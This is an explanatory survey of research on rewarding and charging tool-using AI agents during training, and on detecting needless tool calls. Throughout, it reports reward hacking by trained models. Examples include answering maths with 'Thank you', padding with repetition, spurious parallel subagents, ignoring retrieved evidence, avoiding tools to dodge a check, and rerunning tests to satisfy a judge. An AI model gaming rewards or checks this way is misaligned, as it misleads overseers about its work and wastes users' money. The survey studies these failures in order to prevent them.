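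The 53.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the lead comes from one set of 40 problems. On that set, the combined method got 82.5% and the two simpler methods got 60% each. On the other four sets, the averages for all three methods are within a point of one another. The combined method did better on the two other models, where it beat rewarding correct answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points. Cheng and colleagues also report the best version saved during each run, which makes a method that later breaks down look better than it is.

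The weakest-step method failed when it was the only reward. By round 270, its training reward was rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without using the steps that follow, and it didn't mark polite remarks as mistakes. A response with one harmless step has no weak step, so it scores well. In the main experiments, supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

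Two other failures depended on details of the training. In one, the algorithm compared a response's steps with the average step in other responses, which penalised responses with more steps. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that separated steps and wrote each response as one long step. Rahman and colleagues found almost the same collapse with their third method.

The other failure came when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards while still rewarding correct answers. At round 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that ended in a correct answer, and the answer checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five rounds. Using a repetition detector to score those responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed, such as saying the same thing in different words. PURE neither adds reward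 for repetition nor penalizes it.

### Temporary rewards for starting helpers

A developer can also limit step rewards by stopping them partway through training. The agent gets guidance while it learns the basics and then trains on results alone. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot used this approach to train a model that coordinates up to 100 helpers, or subagents, at once. Moonshot trained the coordinating model but not the subagents.

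A coordinating model that earns reward only for the result may never discover that helpers are useful, and may do all the work itself. Kimi Team calls this "serial collapse". To prevent it, Moonshot rewarded the model for starting subagents, which created a new problem. The model could start many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, a hack that Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". Moonshot therefore added a third reward, for subtasks that the subagents finished:

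reward = λ₁ × *parallel* + λ₂ × *finish* + *performance*.

*Parallel* is the reward for starting subagents, *finish* depends on the share of subtasks completed, and *performance* is the score for the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fell to zero during training. Kimi's website describes this as a gradual shift from encouraging parallel work to rewarding success at the task.

The finish reward blocks the simplest version of the hack, which is to start subagents that achieve nothing. It might still reward trivial subtasks that are easy to finish. Reducing both weights to zero is a stronger safeguard, because the agent then gets no reward just for starting a subagent or finishing a subtask.

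Moonshot also limited how long the agents could work, using a measure called *critical steps*. A task runs in stages. In each stage, the measure adds the coordinating model's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

Suppose a task needs 30 lookups. One agent working alone takes 30 steps. If a coordinating model instead uses one step to start three subagents, which each do ten lookups in parallel, the task takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. Starting ten more subagents that each take one pointless step keeps the count at 11, so the model gains nothing by adding them.

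It loses nothing either, although the total number of steps has risen from 31 to 41. Critical steps measure how long the customer waits, but a customer who pays for every subagent's work would still pay for the ten useless steps.

According to Kimi Team, using subagents cut the time for broad searches by a factor of up to 4.5 and raised the F1 score on one search test from 72.8% to 79.0%. Parallel work and accuracy rose together during training. This suggests that the coordinating model learned to use subagents well, but measuring how much the temporary rewards contributed would require a comparison run without them.

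### Video editing with and without a fading step reward

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) made this kind of comparison using film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose shots, order them, decide where each starts and stops, and finally add sound and transitions. The last task, called Fine Cut, is by far the longest, averaging more than 60 turns even after training on results alone. The agent could use a command line and eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound, with a limit of 100 turns.

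One version of the model earned reward only for the finished edit. For two others, Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored every turn as +1, 0 or −1, and the training algorithm compared the score with those at the same turn in other attempts. The step reward had a weight of 0.5. In one version this weight stayed fixed for all 50 training updates. In the other it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and remained there. Between those points, the weight at update *u* was

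0.5 × [1 − (*u* − 20)/10]³,

so it had already fallen to 0.0625 by update 25. Zhao and colleagues then tested each version four times on 81 tasks from films that the model hadn't seen in training. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the finished edits wherever a fixed rule couldn't.

| Training reward | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a budget |
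|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Result only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Result plus fixed step reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Result plus fading step reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed step reward, the model made more than three times as many tool calls as the version trained on results alone, and often ran out of turns before delivering an edit. After update 30, its step reward kept rising while the quality of its results fell. This is close to churning in a realistic setting, on tasks far longer than the chemistry questions.

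This happened even though the judge had strict instructions. A turn earned +1 only for new and relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task. Routine operations earned nothing, and persistent repetition earned −1. But the repetition rule applied only when the agent ran the same command and got the same output for three turns in a row. Looking at another frame of the film could count as new information, even if the agent already had enough to finish.

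The fading reward gives the best evidence for keeping step rewards on long tasks. On Fine Cut, it beat training on results alone by 45%. On the other three tasks, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.568 and 0.559. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut attempts mix good and bad turns more evenly, so the agent learns less from a single score for the whole attempt. Before training, the judge marked 17% of Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and 9% to 12% bad on the other tasks.

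Some of the extra activity continued after the step rewards stopped. The model trained on results alone for the last 20 updates but still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the version that had never earned step rewards. On Fine Cut, the extra work may have been worthwhile, because the edits were better. On the task of setting where each shot starts and stops, the model took 54 turns instead of 38 and scored slightly lower, so many of those turns were probably needless. This fits Turner's argument that reward leaves habits behind.

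Choosing when to remove the reward is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues picked updates 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed version go wrong, and they trained with only one random seed, so another run might need a different schedule. A developer with a new task would have to track the results and the step reward separately during training, using a trustworthy measure of results to notice when the two diverged.

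### Deciding what counts as progress

Capping the total reward limits how much an agent can gain from padding, but it doesn't ensure that the reward goes to useful steps. Under PURE, the response "Thank you" earned a good score even though it was a single useless step. The chemistry model's reward for recall also had a fixed maximum, but the model kept making useless calls until the reward included precision.

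Potential-based reward doesn't have this weakness, because the agent later loses whatever it earned from an empty step. But it doesn't change which behaviour is best under the original reward, so it keeps that reward's mistakes. In the worked example at the start, the agent rewarded with a tenth of gross value would still do best by stopping after nine actions instead of seven, though it might learn to do so faster.

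It also requires the developer to put a number on progress. Klassen's slides give two easy cases. The potential can be based on the distance to the goal for an agent crossing a grid, or on the number of flags left for one collecting flags in order. For a coding agent, the potential could rise with the number of tests that pass, if the developer has a good set of tests.

The ideal potential of a state is the highest total reward that the agent can expect from there. Klassen notes that learning would be easy with that potential, because each step's reward would immediately show whether the step was a mistake. But a developer who knew those values would already know the best action in every state.

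A rough estimate can still help, and the theorem holds even if the estimate is wrong. But a bad estimate slows or misdirects learning. If the potential is high for a file unrelated to the fault, the agent earns reward for opening it and loses reward for leaving. In theory the agent eventually learns that the visit was pointless, but training may end before it does.

The search for whether a supplier has ever gone bankrupt is harder than any of these cases. If the supplier has a clean record, useful and useless searches both find nothing. Checking the register of the country where the company used to trade may greatly increase the chance that the final answer is right, while checking the same news archive under a slightly different spelling may add almost nothing. To reward the first search more than the second, the developer needs an estimate of how much each empty result reduced the uncertainty.

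## The case for charging the agent for each action

A developer can usually find a search's price in the provider's published rates and its delay in the log, but measuring how much an empty result reduced the uncertainty is hard. Some researchers therefore deduct a penalty for each step's price and delay from the agent's reward during training, instead of trying to score the step's value. In the worked example at the start, this deduction made the agent stop exactly where the client wanted.

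### When one more call is worth making

Suppose an agent earns a reward *R* for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and its developer deducts a charge *c* for each tool call. The agent has a chance *p*₀ of being right if it answers now, and *p*₁ if it makes one more call first. Answering now earns *p*₀*R* on average. Making the call first earns *p*₁*R* − *c*. The call is therefore worth making when

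(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*R* > *c*.

If a call raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.74, and the reward *R* for a correct answer is 1, the call adds 0.04 to the expected reward. The agent should make the call if the charge *c* is below 0.04 and answer immediately if it is above 0.04.

In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule for tools with different costs. The agent should add a tool if the expected gain per unit of cost is at least λ, the price of one unit. It therefore can't choose tools by usefulness alone. Suppose a company register adds 0.30 to the chance of success and costs 3 units, while a news search adds 0.20 and costs 1. The register adds 0.10 per unit and the news search 0.20, so if λ is 0.15, only the news search is worth using, even though the register adds more in total.

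An agent that looks only one call ahead can also stop too soon. Suppose the chemistry model can make two linked lookups, first of a compound's number and then of its weight, with a charge of 0.10 for each. Together they raise the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.90. The first call alone doesn't raise it, so an agent following the rule skips that call, even though the pair would gain 0.40 for a total charge of 0.20.

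Feng and colleagues therefore compare stopping with the best result from any longer list of tools. They used past tasks whose required tools were known to train a small separate program to make that comparison before the agent starts work. On a test of retail customer service, the program gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the 7 lookup tools, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did with all 7.

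### Why one charge doesn't fit every task

The right charge for an action depends on what the answer is worth, but training usually gives every correct answer the same reward of 1. If a search costs 1 cent, the charge should be 0.01 when the answer is worth $1 and 0.00001 when it is worth $1,000. An agent trained with a charge of 0.01 would skip a search that raised its chance of answering the $1,000 question correctly by half a percentage point, an improvement worth $5. On a question worth 10 cents, the same agent would spend 1 cent on a search that raised its chance by 2 percentage points, an improvement worth only a fifth of a cent.

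Requests rarely mention the stakes, which a developer would need to know to scale the reward to match. For example, two customers might ask whether the same supplier has ever gone bankrupt, one before ordering printer paper and the other before ordering engine parts.

Long tasks cause a separate problem. A charge of 0.02 per turn adds up to only 0.06 over a three-turn task, but to 1.28 over a 64-turn software repair. That is more than the reward for success, so the agent does best by giving up immediately.

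Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, responds to this with a charge that flattens out. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the total charge for an amount of effort *x* as

[(1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)],

where *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. If *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, the charge for a little more effort falls to half its starting level when *x* is 3 and to a tenth when *x* is 99. Extra work is then expensive on an easy request and cheap on a long one. The drawback is that an agent that has gone astray after hundreds of calls loses very little by carrying on.

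Cursor's measure of effort combines the number of tool calls, the number of turns and several kinds of token. An agent could more easily avoid a charge on only one of these, much as the mathematics models changed their step counts by merging a whole solution into one step. Even with the combined measure, Cursor's model learned to make several calls in parallel, which can reduce the number of turns but not the number of calls.

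### Multiplying instead of subtracting

The best-known design of this kind is OTC, which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, based on the idea that each question has a smallest number of calls with which a given model can answer it. OTC multiplies two scores:

reward = correctness × efficiency.

Correctness is 1 or 0. Efficiency depends on *m*, the number of calls in the attempt, and *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. If *n* is at least 1, the formula simplifies to

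efficiency = sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*)).

If the model has answered correctly without any calls, *n* is 0 and the formula becomes cos(π*m* / (2*m* + *K*)), where *K* was 4 in the search experiments, the most calls that the model could make. A correct attempt then earns these rewards:

| Calls in the attempt | Fewest known: 0 | Fewest known: 1 | Fewest known: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
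| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Multiplying is safer than subtracting because a wrong answer earns zero however few calls the model made. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to a hard question and a 25% chance of answering correctly after four searches. With the first column of the table, guessing earns 0.10 on average and searching earns 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, so the model should search. If the developer instead subtracts 0.125 per call, a correct answer after four searches still loses half a point, but so does a wrong one. Searching then earns 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 on average, so guessing is better. When Wang and colleagues added an efficiency score to the correctness score, their model learned to raise its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

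But multiplying the reward by efficiency penalizes a call more as the model's chance of success rises. A first call that lowers efficiency from 1 to 0.87 is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 15% of its current level. A chance of 0.10 has to rise to 0.12, but a chance of 0.70 has to rise to 0.81, so the model should skip the call that would take it to 0.74. Wang and colleagues argue formally that OTC preserves accuracy, but their argument concerns an ideal model that gets every question right.

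The experiments compared OTC with training that rewarded only correct answers. These results are for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on one set of factual questions. PPO, an older training algorithm, doesn't compare groups of attempts, so the PPO version of OTC treats zero calls as the target for every question.

| Model and algorithm | Calls, answers only | Calls, OTC | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, OTC |
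|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 3B, GRPO | 1.43 | 1.01 | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 7B, PPO | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 1.70 | 0.99 | 39.9% | 44.4% |

The largest reduction in calls, 68%, barely lowered accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell by nearly 5 points under PPO, which suggests that it skipped necessary searches.

Some of the reduction in tool calls may have come from the prompt. For the search experiments, Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to make every search count, and prompts that discourage tool use can reduce calls without any training. They did not change the prompt in their experiments with a code runner, where OTC still cut calls by half to two-thirds. Accuracy there stayed the same in one comparison and fell by 3.3 points in the other three, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

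### A free allowance

OTC reduces the reward as soon as an attempt exceeds the known minimum. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, let the model make some extra calls for free. They trained models to use 343 tools for tasks such as banking, travel and email, with a reward for completing the steps on a reference chain. Like the recall reward in the chemistry experiment, this encourages extra calls, so they added a penalty,

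−0.5 × max(0, calls − *B*) / *B*,

where *B* is the number of calls in the reference chain plus half as many again, rounded up. A task that needs 4 calls has a *B* of 6. Six calls cost nothing, and 12 calls cost 0.5. This penalty counts for only 0.15 of its value in the total reward, so the six excess calls lower the total by 0.075. Leaving out one of the four required steps lowers it by at least 0.125, so the model should lean towards doing slightly too much.

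To test the allowance, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with different penalties and gave it three tests of tool use.

| Penalty in training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| On every call beyond the reference number | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Only on calls beyond the allowance | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

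On two of the three tests, charging without an allowance was worse than not charging. On the first test, charging with an allowance was clearly best, but the scores were also sensitive to other changes. When Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different model to generate the training data, the score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, about as much as it fell when they removed the allowance.

The allowance also depends on a reference chain, which many tasks don't have. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, instead sets the allowance at a fixed number of tokens, *N*. A successful attempt of *n* tokens earns 1 if *n* is within the allowance and 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) if it is longer, where α sets the strength of the charge. Each doubling in length beyond the allowance lowers the reward by the same amount. The charge doesn't apply to failed attempts, so the agent isn't penalized further for a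 long search that fails.

### When agents learn to do too little

The main objection to charging for actions is that agents may stop taking useful ones, much as reverse churning leaves clients with advisers who do nothing for their fee. *S1-VL* (2026) describes how ScienceOne AI ran into this problem when training a model to answer questions about scientific images. The model could write code to crop an image or zoom in on a detail. Its original reward gave a weight of 0.5 to the answer, 0.3 to whether the reasoning was consistent, and 0.2 to a tool score. The model received the full tool score if it made at most one tool call, and the score fell with each additional call.

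The model learned never to use the tool. Zero calls and one call both earned the full tool score, but a judge also checked whether the cropped image contained the information needed for the answer, and a bad crop lowered the consistency score. A model that never cropped an image avoided that check.

ScienceOne AI fixed this by giving zero calls a tool score of 0 and adding a bonus for using the tool at least once, each with a weight of 0.1. The model stopped avoiding the tool, but the new reward favors making a call even when none is needed. A correct answer with perfectly consistent reasoning scores 0.8 without any calls, 1.0 with one call and 0.9 with eight. A model that can read the answer straight from the image therefore still gains 0.2 by making a needless crop, though only the first call raises the score.

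*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a similar bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer that used a cropping tool. With the bonus, one of the two models, Qwen2.5-VL, called the tool much more often, both on questions it would otherwise have got wrong and on questions it could already answer. The bonus increased both the benefit and the harm from calls.

An agent can act too little even when there is no charge for each action. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a visual agent used its tool about 20% of the time early in ordinary GRPO training and then stopped using it, although its accuracy kept rising. In *ParaVT* (2026), an agent that answered questions about videos went from 2.5 calls per attempt to none within seven training steps. Neither agent was charged for its calls. When accuracy rises as the calls disappear, the agent may not have needed the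 tool, so the number of calls alone doesn't show that a charge is too high.

Kimi Team found a less visible form of the problem. Models that Moonshot had trained under rigid length limits often couldn't use a higher limit later. They still cut their reasoning short when given more room on a hard question. This is a serious fault for a customer with an important question, because asking the agent to take more care might not help.

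### Charging only where the agent already succeeds

Moonshot addressed this with a method called Toggle, which alternates between two training phases at regular intervals. In one phase, the model can use as many tokens as the system allows. In the other, if the model's average accuracy on a problem has reached a set threshold, a correct answer earns no reward when it exceeds that problem's token budget. If accuracy is below the threshold, a correct answer of any length earns full reward. Moonshot sets each budget at the start of training, based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers to that problem.

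Toggle cut the output of K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers to general science questions. These results are about tokens, so they don't show how Toggle would affect tool calls.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, apply a similar condition to tool calls with a method called EAPO. The model attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without access to tools, which helps to show whether it needs them. If *d* is the share of attempts that fail, a correct attempt earns

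*d* + (1 − *d*) × *e*^−(extra calls),

where extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, two extra calls cut the reward to 0.24. If only two succeed, the same two calls leave it at 0.89.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, EAPO reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% on average across three small models and raised their average scores by 7% to 10%. Part of the improvement came from another change, which made training focus on words the model was less sure of. When Chen and colleagues removed only the charge, calls on one set of factual questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On mathematics, the number of calls barely changed. They criticise OTC for charging the same on hard and easy questions, but they didn't compare EAPO with it.

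*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in GRPO. If a developer combines a small charge with the score for correctness, the charge has little effect because differences in correctness dominate the group comparison. A large charge discourages useful calls. The paper instead scores efficiency separately, and only among correct attempts, giving an attempt with *T* calls a score of 1/(*T* + 1).

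In the earlier group of four attempts, the two correct ones made 2 and 10 calls, and each has an advantage of +1 for accuracy. For efficiency, the short one gets +1 and the long one gets −1. With the weight of 0.15 that Yan and colleagues chose, the totals are about 1.15 and 0.85, so training still strengthens the long attempt, but less than the short one. If the long attempt had made only 3 calls, the totals would be the same, because with two correct attempts the efficiency advantage depends only on which was shorter. The charge therefore no longer reflects what the extra calls cost the customer.

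This method cut the rate of tool use from 98% under ordinary GRPO to 2%, and accuracy improved. The weight on the charge needed careful tuning. Average accuracy over five tests of image understanding and mathematics was 75.4% with no charge, 76.5% with a weight of 0.10, 77.7% with 0.15 and 75.8% with 0.20.

Designers can also charge the agent only for calls that look bad. Yang and colleagues penalised calls that a judge model labelled needless, and *ToolSciVer* (2026) describes graded penalties for malformed calls, failed calls and repeated errors. This approach avoids penalising sound calls, but it requires a reliable way to identify the bad ones.

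Charges based on a model's own successes don't need such a judge, but they can reward a lucky guess as if it were efficient. Suppose a developer trains an agent to find out whether suppliers have ever gone bankrupt, and 95% of the suppliers in the training data have clean records. An agent that always answers "no" without searching is right 95% of the time and earns 0.95 on average. Under OTC, an agent that makes one search and always finds the truth earns only 0.87 for each clean supplier, because a guess has already succeeded with zero calls. Its overall average is also about 0.87, so training favours guessing, even though the customer most needs to know about the bankrupt suppliers. EAPO would discourage the search even more, because it charges most where the model usually succeeds. Allowing one free search would solve the problem in this case, since searching would then earn 1 and guessing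 would still earn 0.95.

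## Whether needless action can be told from useful action

The number of calls an agent makes isn't enough to tell whether it is churning or serving its user well. An agent that always answers "no" without searching, for example, makes very few calls. This problem affects every remedy considered so far. A supervisor who polices activity has to know which calls to object to, and a developer who rewards steps has to know which ones made progress. Rewarding results or penalizing calls leaves those decisions to the agent, but somebody still has to check whether the agent now does too much or too little.

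Needless actions are hard to tell from useful ones because a tool call's usefulness depends on the benefit that could be expected before it was made, while a log records only what it returned. Tests range from counting the calls in the log to rerunning the whole task without them. Tests that use more information avoid some errors but introduce others.

### Counting calls

Suppose the research agent from the opening example makes 40 tool calls at 5 cents each and correctly reports that a supplier has never gone bankrupt. The log is invented, so its last two columns can include information that no real log contains.

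| What the agent did | Calls | Worth making | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the company's present and former names | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Checked the national insolvency register under both names; no record | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Queried a foreign register, which timed out, and sent the same query again; no record | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Checked court records as a second source; no record | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated one of the national register queries; no record each time | 7 | 0 | 7 |
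| Searched one news archive under 12 spellings; same articles each time | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Read pages about the supplier's products | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 16 | 24 |

Counting exact repeats flags eight calls. Seven are needless, but the other retried the foreign register after a failed call and got the answer. The count also misses 17 needless calls, because some differ in spelling and the others each read a different product page.

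Counting the calls that found nothing is worse, because it flags 12 calls and five of those were worth making, including the check of court records. Suppose that after the clean register results there was still a 2% chance that the registers had missed a bankruptcy, that court records would reveal half of such cases, and that missing one would cost the company $5,000. The check was then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50 and cost 5 cents, but in the log it looks the same as the seven pointless repeats.

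A supervisor could instead compare the total with a baseline. If similar questions usually take 20 calls, this run has an excess of 20, close to the true figure of 24. But the comparison doesn't identify the excess calls, and a question about a supplier with several former names might need 40. If the vendor's agent pads every task, the usual number is also 40 and the comparison shows no excess.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) suggests building a baseline that doesn't depend on one vendor by running several different agents on the same task and keeping only the tools that every successful run used. This removes habits peculiar to one agent but not habits they all share. It also drops a tool that was essential to one route if another agent succeeded by a route that didn't use it.

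To calculate the cost per success, the supervisor also has to know which answers were right. Suppose this agent makes 40 calls on each of ten tasks, for $20 in total, and gets eight right, or $2.50 per success. A version that stops after 12 calls spends $6 and gets five right, or $1.20 per success. The shorter runs cost about half as much per success, but the longer runs get three more answers right for an extra $4.67 each, which is cheap if a mistake costs thousands. A broker's cost-to-equity ratio is easier to interpret because the costs come out of the same money that the trading is meant to increase, while a search log has nothing equivalent to equity.

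### Rules for calls that rarely help

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (*Lean4AgenticRL*, 2026) wrote rules against pointless steps while training agents to repair software and work at a command line. They divided each attempt into stages, such as writing a fix and testing it, and rewarded the agent for completing each stage as well as the whole task. A language model judged some of the stages. If a stage required repeated fixing and retesting, the agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without changing anything.

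They therefore added six rules that a program can check. An agent breaks a rule if it runs the same command three times in a row, or reruns a command within a stage without changing anything in between. The other four rules cover commands that do nothing, commands that print fixed text, scripts that only print fixed text, and turns before the final one that contain no action.

A step that breaks a rule gets a reward of −1 or lower, whatever it would otherwise have earned. Obeying the rules earns nothing, so the agent can't turn them into a new source of reward. (The stage rewards and penalties applied only to tasks where every attempt failed or at least 75% succeeded, because results alone give a less stable signal there.)

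To test the penalties, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without them. Without penalties, repeated commands became 66.8% more common than before training. The agent also made 18.7% more tool calls than the version trained with penalties, and it solved 49.4% of the test problems, compared with 56.0% for that version. With penalties, the forbidden behaviour almost disappeared. This doesn't show how much padding the rules missed, but the lower number of tool calls suggests that the agent didn't simply switch to another kind of padding.

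Rules like these can also flag useful steps, such as waiting for a server to start or rerunning an unchanged test that sometimes fails at random. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic detectors with human judgement on 200 runs by coding agents. Two people labelled each run separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Fault | Share of flagged runs that had it | Share of faulty runs flagged | Agreement between the two people |
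|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate steps | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| Steps whose results had no later effect | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| A run too long for its progress | 80% | 83% | 88% |

The detectors did well on simple faults, though He and colleagues tuned them on 80 of the 200 runs, which may have inflated the results. The detectors were much less reliable on faults that depend on how the developer organised the work. The labels also apply to whole runs, so they don't show how often a detector flags the right call.

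He and colleagues didn't count a rerun as a duplicate if the agent had edited the code since the last run, or if the command's output changes over time. Without these exemptions, false alarms increased. In the log of 40 calls, a similar exemption for failed calls would exclude the foreign register retry and leave only the seven needless repeats.

A rule that compares commands would still miss the 12 spellings. *TraceLite* (2026) instead compares the results that the calls returned. When GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, repaired software, 41.75% of the results overlapped with another result in the same run. The share of waste must be lower, because the figure counts both results in an overlapping pair and the agent may have needed one of them.

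### Whether the agent used the result

Tracing checks whether an agent's later reasoning uses the result of a call. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) define "tool-call hacking" as earning high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers without relying on what the tools returned. They studied only tools that retrieve information, because a model can ignore a page it has fetched and still sound well informed.

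Their training method gives every retrieved passage an ID number. After each call, the agent must say whether the result helped and, if it did, cite the passages before continuing. A program checks that the cited numbers exist. In a sample of steps, the researchers replace the cited passages with unrelated text and measure whether the agent becomes less confident that the result helped. If the agent had called a result unhelpful, they insert a passage that looks relevant and check that the agent's confidence rises. A judge model also scores how well the cited passages support the final answer.

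For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained another agent with the same tools but rewarded it only for correct format and correct answers. It sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens pages. In another test, they replaced a tool's response with the word "content". DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained with the same two kinds of reward but fewer tools, often carried on as if it had found what it needed. The agent that had learned to cite its evidence marked the response as unhelpful and tried another tool.

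The method is better at detecting ignored evidence than at preventing waste. The agent loses no reward for a needless search if it honestly marks the result as unhelpful. An attempt with no tool calls gets no reward for citations or for a supported answer, so the agent has a reason to make at least one call even when it already knows the answer. In the log of 40 calls, tracing would flag the six product pages, which the answer doesn't use. It might not flag any of the seven repeated register queries, because each returned something relevant that the agent could cite.

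Tracing seems most useful for actions that change something. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent about to refund a charge should first establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and has the right amount. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't establish this, even if the refund turns out to be correct. The paper also points out that a record shows what information the agent had, but not what the model relied on.

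Researchers often ask another model to read an agent's record and decide which calls mattered. In *CARE-PO*, a judge model examined 221 attempts by two Qwen models at GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, and judged 68% of the calls removable. The most common kind of removable call returned nothing new and did little harm to accuracy. Repeated calls were more strongly associated with wrong answers.

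The paper's training results partly support this judge's labels. Training cut the smaller model's calls from 8.26 to 3.42 per question, while its success rate barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. But the judge had marked 21% of the removed calls as necessary, or about one per question. Some of these may have come from attempts that would have failed anyway, and the judge may have been wrong about others.

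*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) uses a judge to sort the needless calls of image-reading agents into repeats, searches for the wrong thing, uses of the wrong tool, and calls whose results the agent never used. A penalty in training cut repeats from 13.5% of calls to 1.0%, but choosing the wrong tool remained the largest problem, which a developer who removed only repeats would have missed.

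Judges can be too strict about which actions are useful. The judge that Yang and colleagues used to penalise needless searches had instructions to count double-checking as needless, so it would penalise the check of court records. Judges can also be too generous. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) looked at questions where a judge had decided that a tool made a genuine contribution. One image-reading agent could answer 59.7% of those questions without tools, and another could answer 79.4%.

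### What happens without the call

A more direct test compares the agent's answers with and without a tool call. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into training for agents that write code to crop or enlarge images. The agent answers just before its tool call and again after considering the result. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the value of the call is the later score minus the earlier one.

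| Answer before | Answer after | Value | How TACO treats the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | Useful, so it gets credit |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | Misleading, so it gets the blame |
| Right | Right | 0 | Redundant, so it gets no credit for the answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Necessary but failed, so it gets no blame for the answer |

When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, the model learned to write its answer early, which raised both scores. Average accuracy on five tests was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference. The agent trained on the difference was also faster than five comparable agents on every test that the researchers timed. On one test it took 2.3 seconds per question, while the next most accurate agent took 3.6. The researchers attribute this speed to fewer tool calls.

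The method needs questions with known answers, and it scores all the calls in an attempt together. The agent also does more reasoning between the two answers, so some of the value the method assigns to a call may come from that reasoning. The label "necessary but failed" is also generous, because the method treats a pointless crop on a hard question the same as a sensible one.

The comparison fails badly in the supplier case. Most suppliers have never gone bankrupt, so the model would probably answer "no" before making any calls, and it would still answer "no" after 40. All 40 calls would then count as redundant, including the 16 that were worth making. The comparison can detect their value only when it is run over many suppliers, including some that have gone bankrupt.

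Repeating a task without tools helps show whether a model knows the answer or got it right by luck. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) counts a question as needing a tool if the model gets it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. The same question can need a tool for one model but not for another. Ten attempts still leave some doubt, because a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

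*AdaVDR* (2026) tests a tool call by bypassing it, and counts the call as necessary only if it had returned useful information that the model can't recover another way. On one test of video research, training with this measure raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6% to 76.2%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared models that had no tool with models that had to use one. Like Zeng and colleagues, it found that tools can lower performance on questions the models already handle well.

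Removing one call at a time can mislead when calls overlap. If two registers hold the same record, the agent still succeeds if either lookup is removed, so each looks needless, but it fails if both are removed. Testing every combination of 40 calls would take more than a trillion runs. *PRISM* (2026) addresses the same problem for whole tools. It removes some combinations of tools in a test environment that resets before each run, and trains a model to predict the results for the rest.

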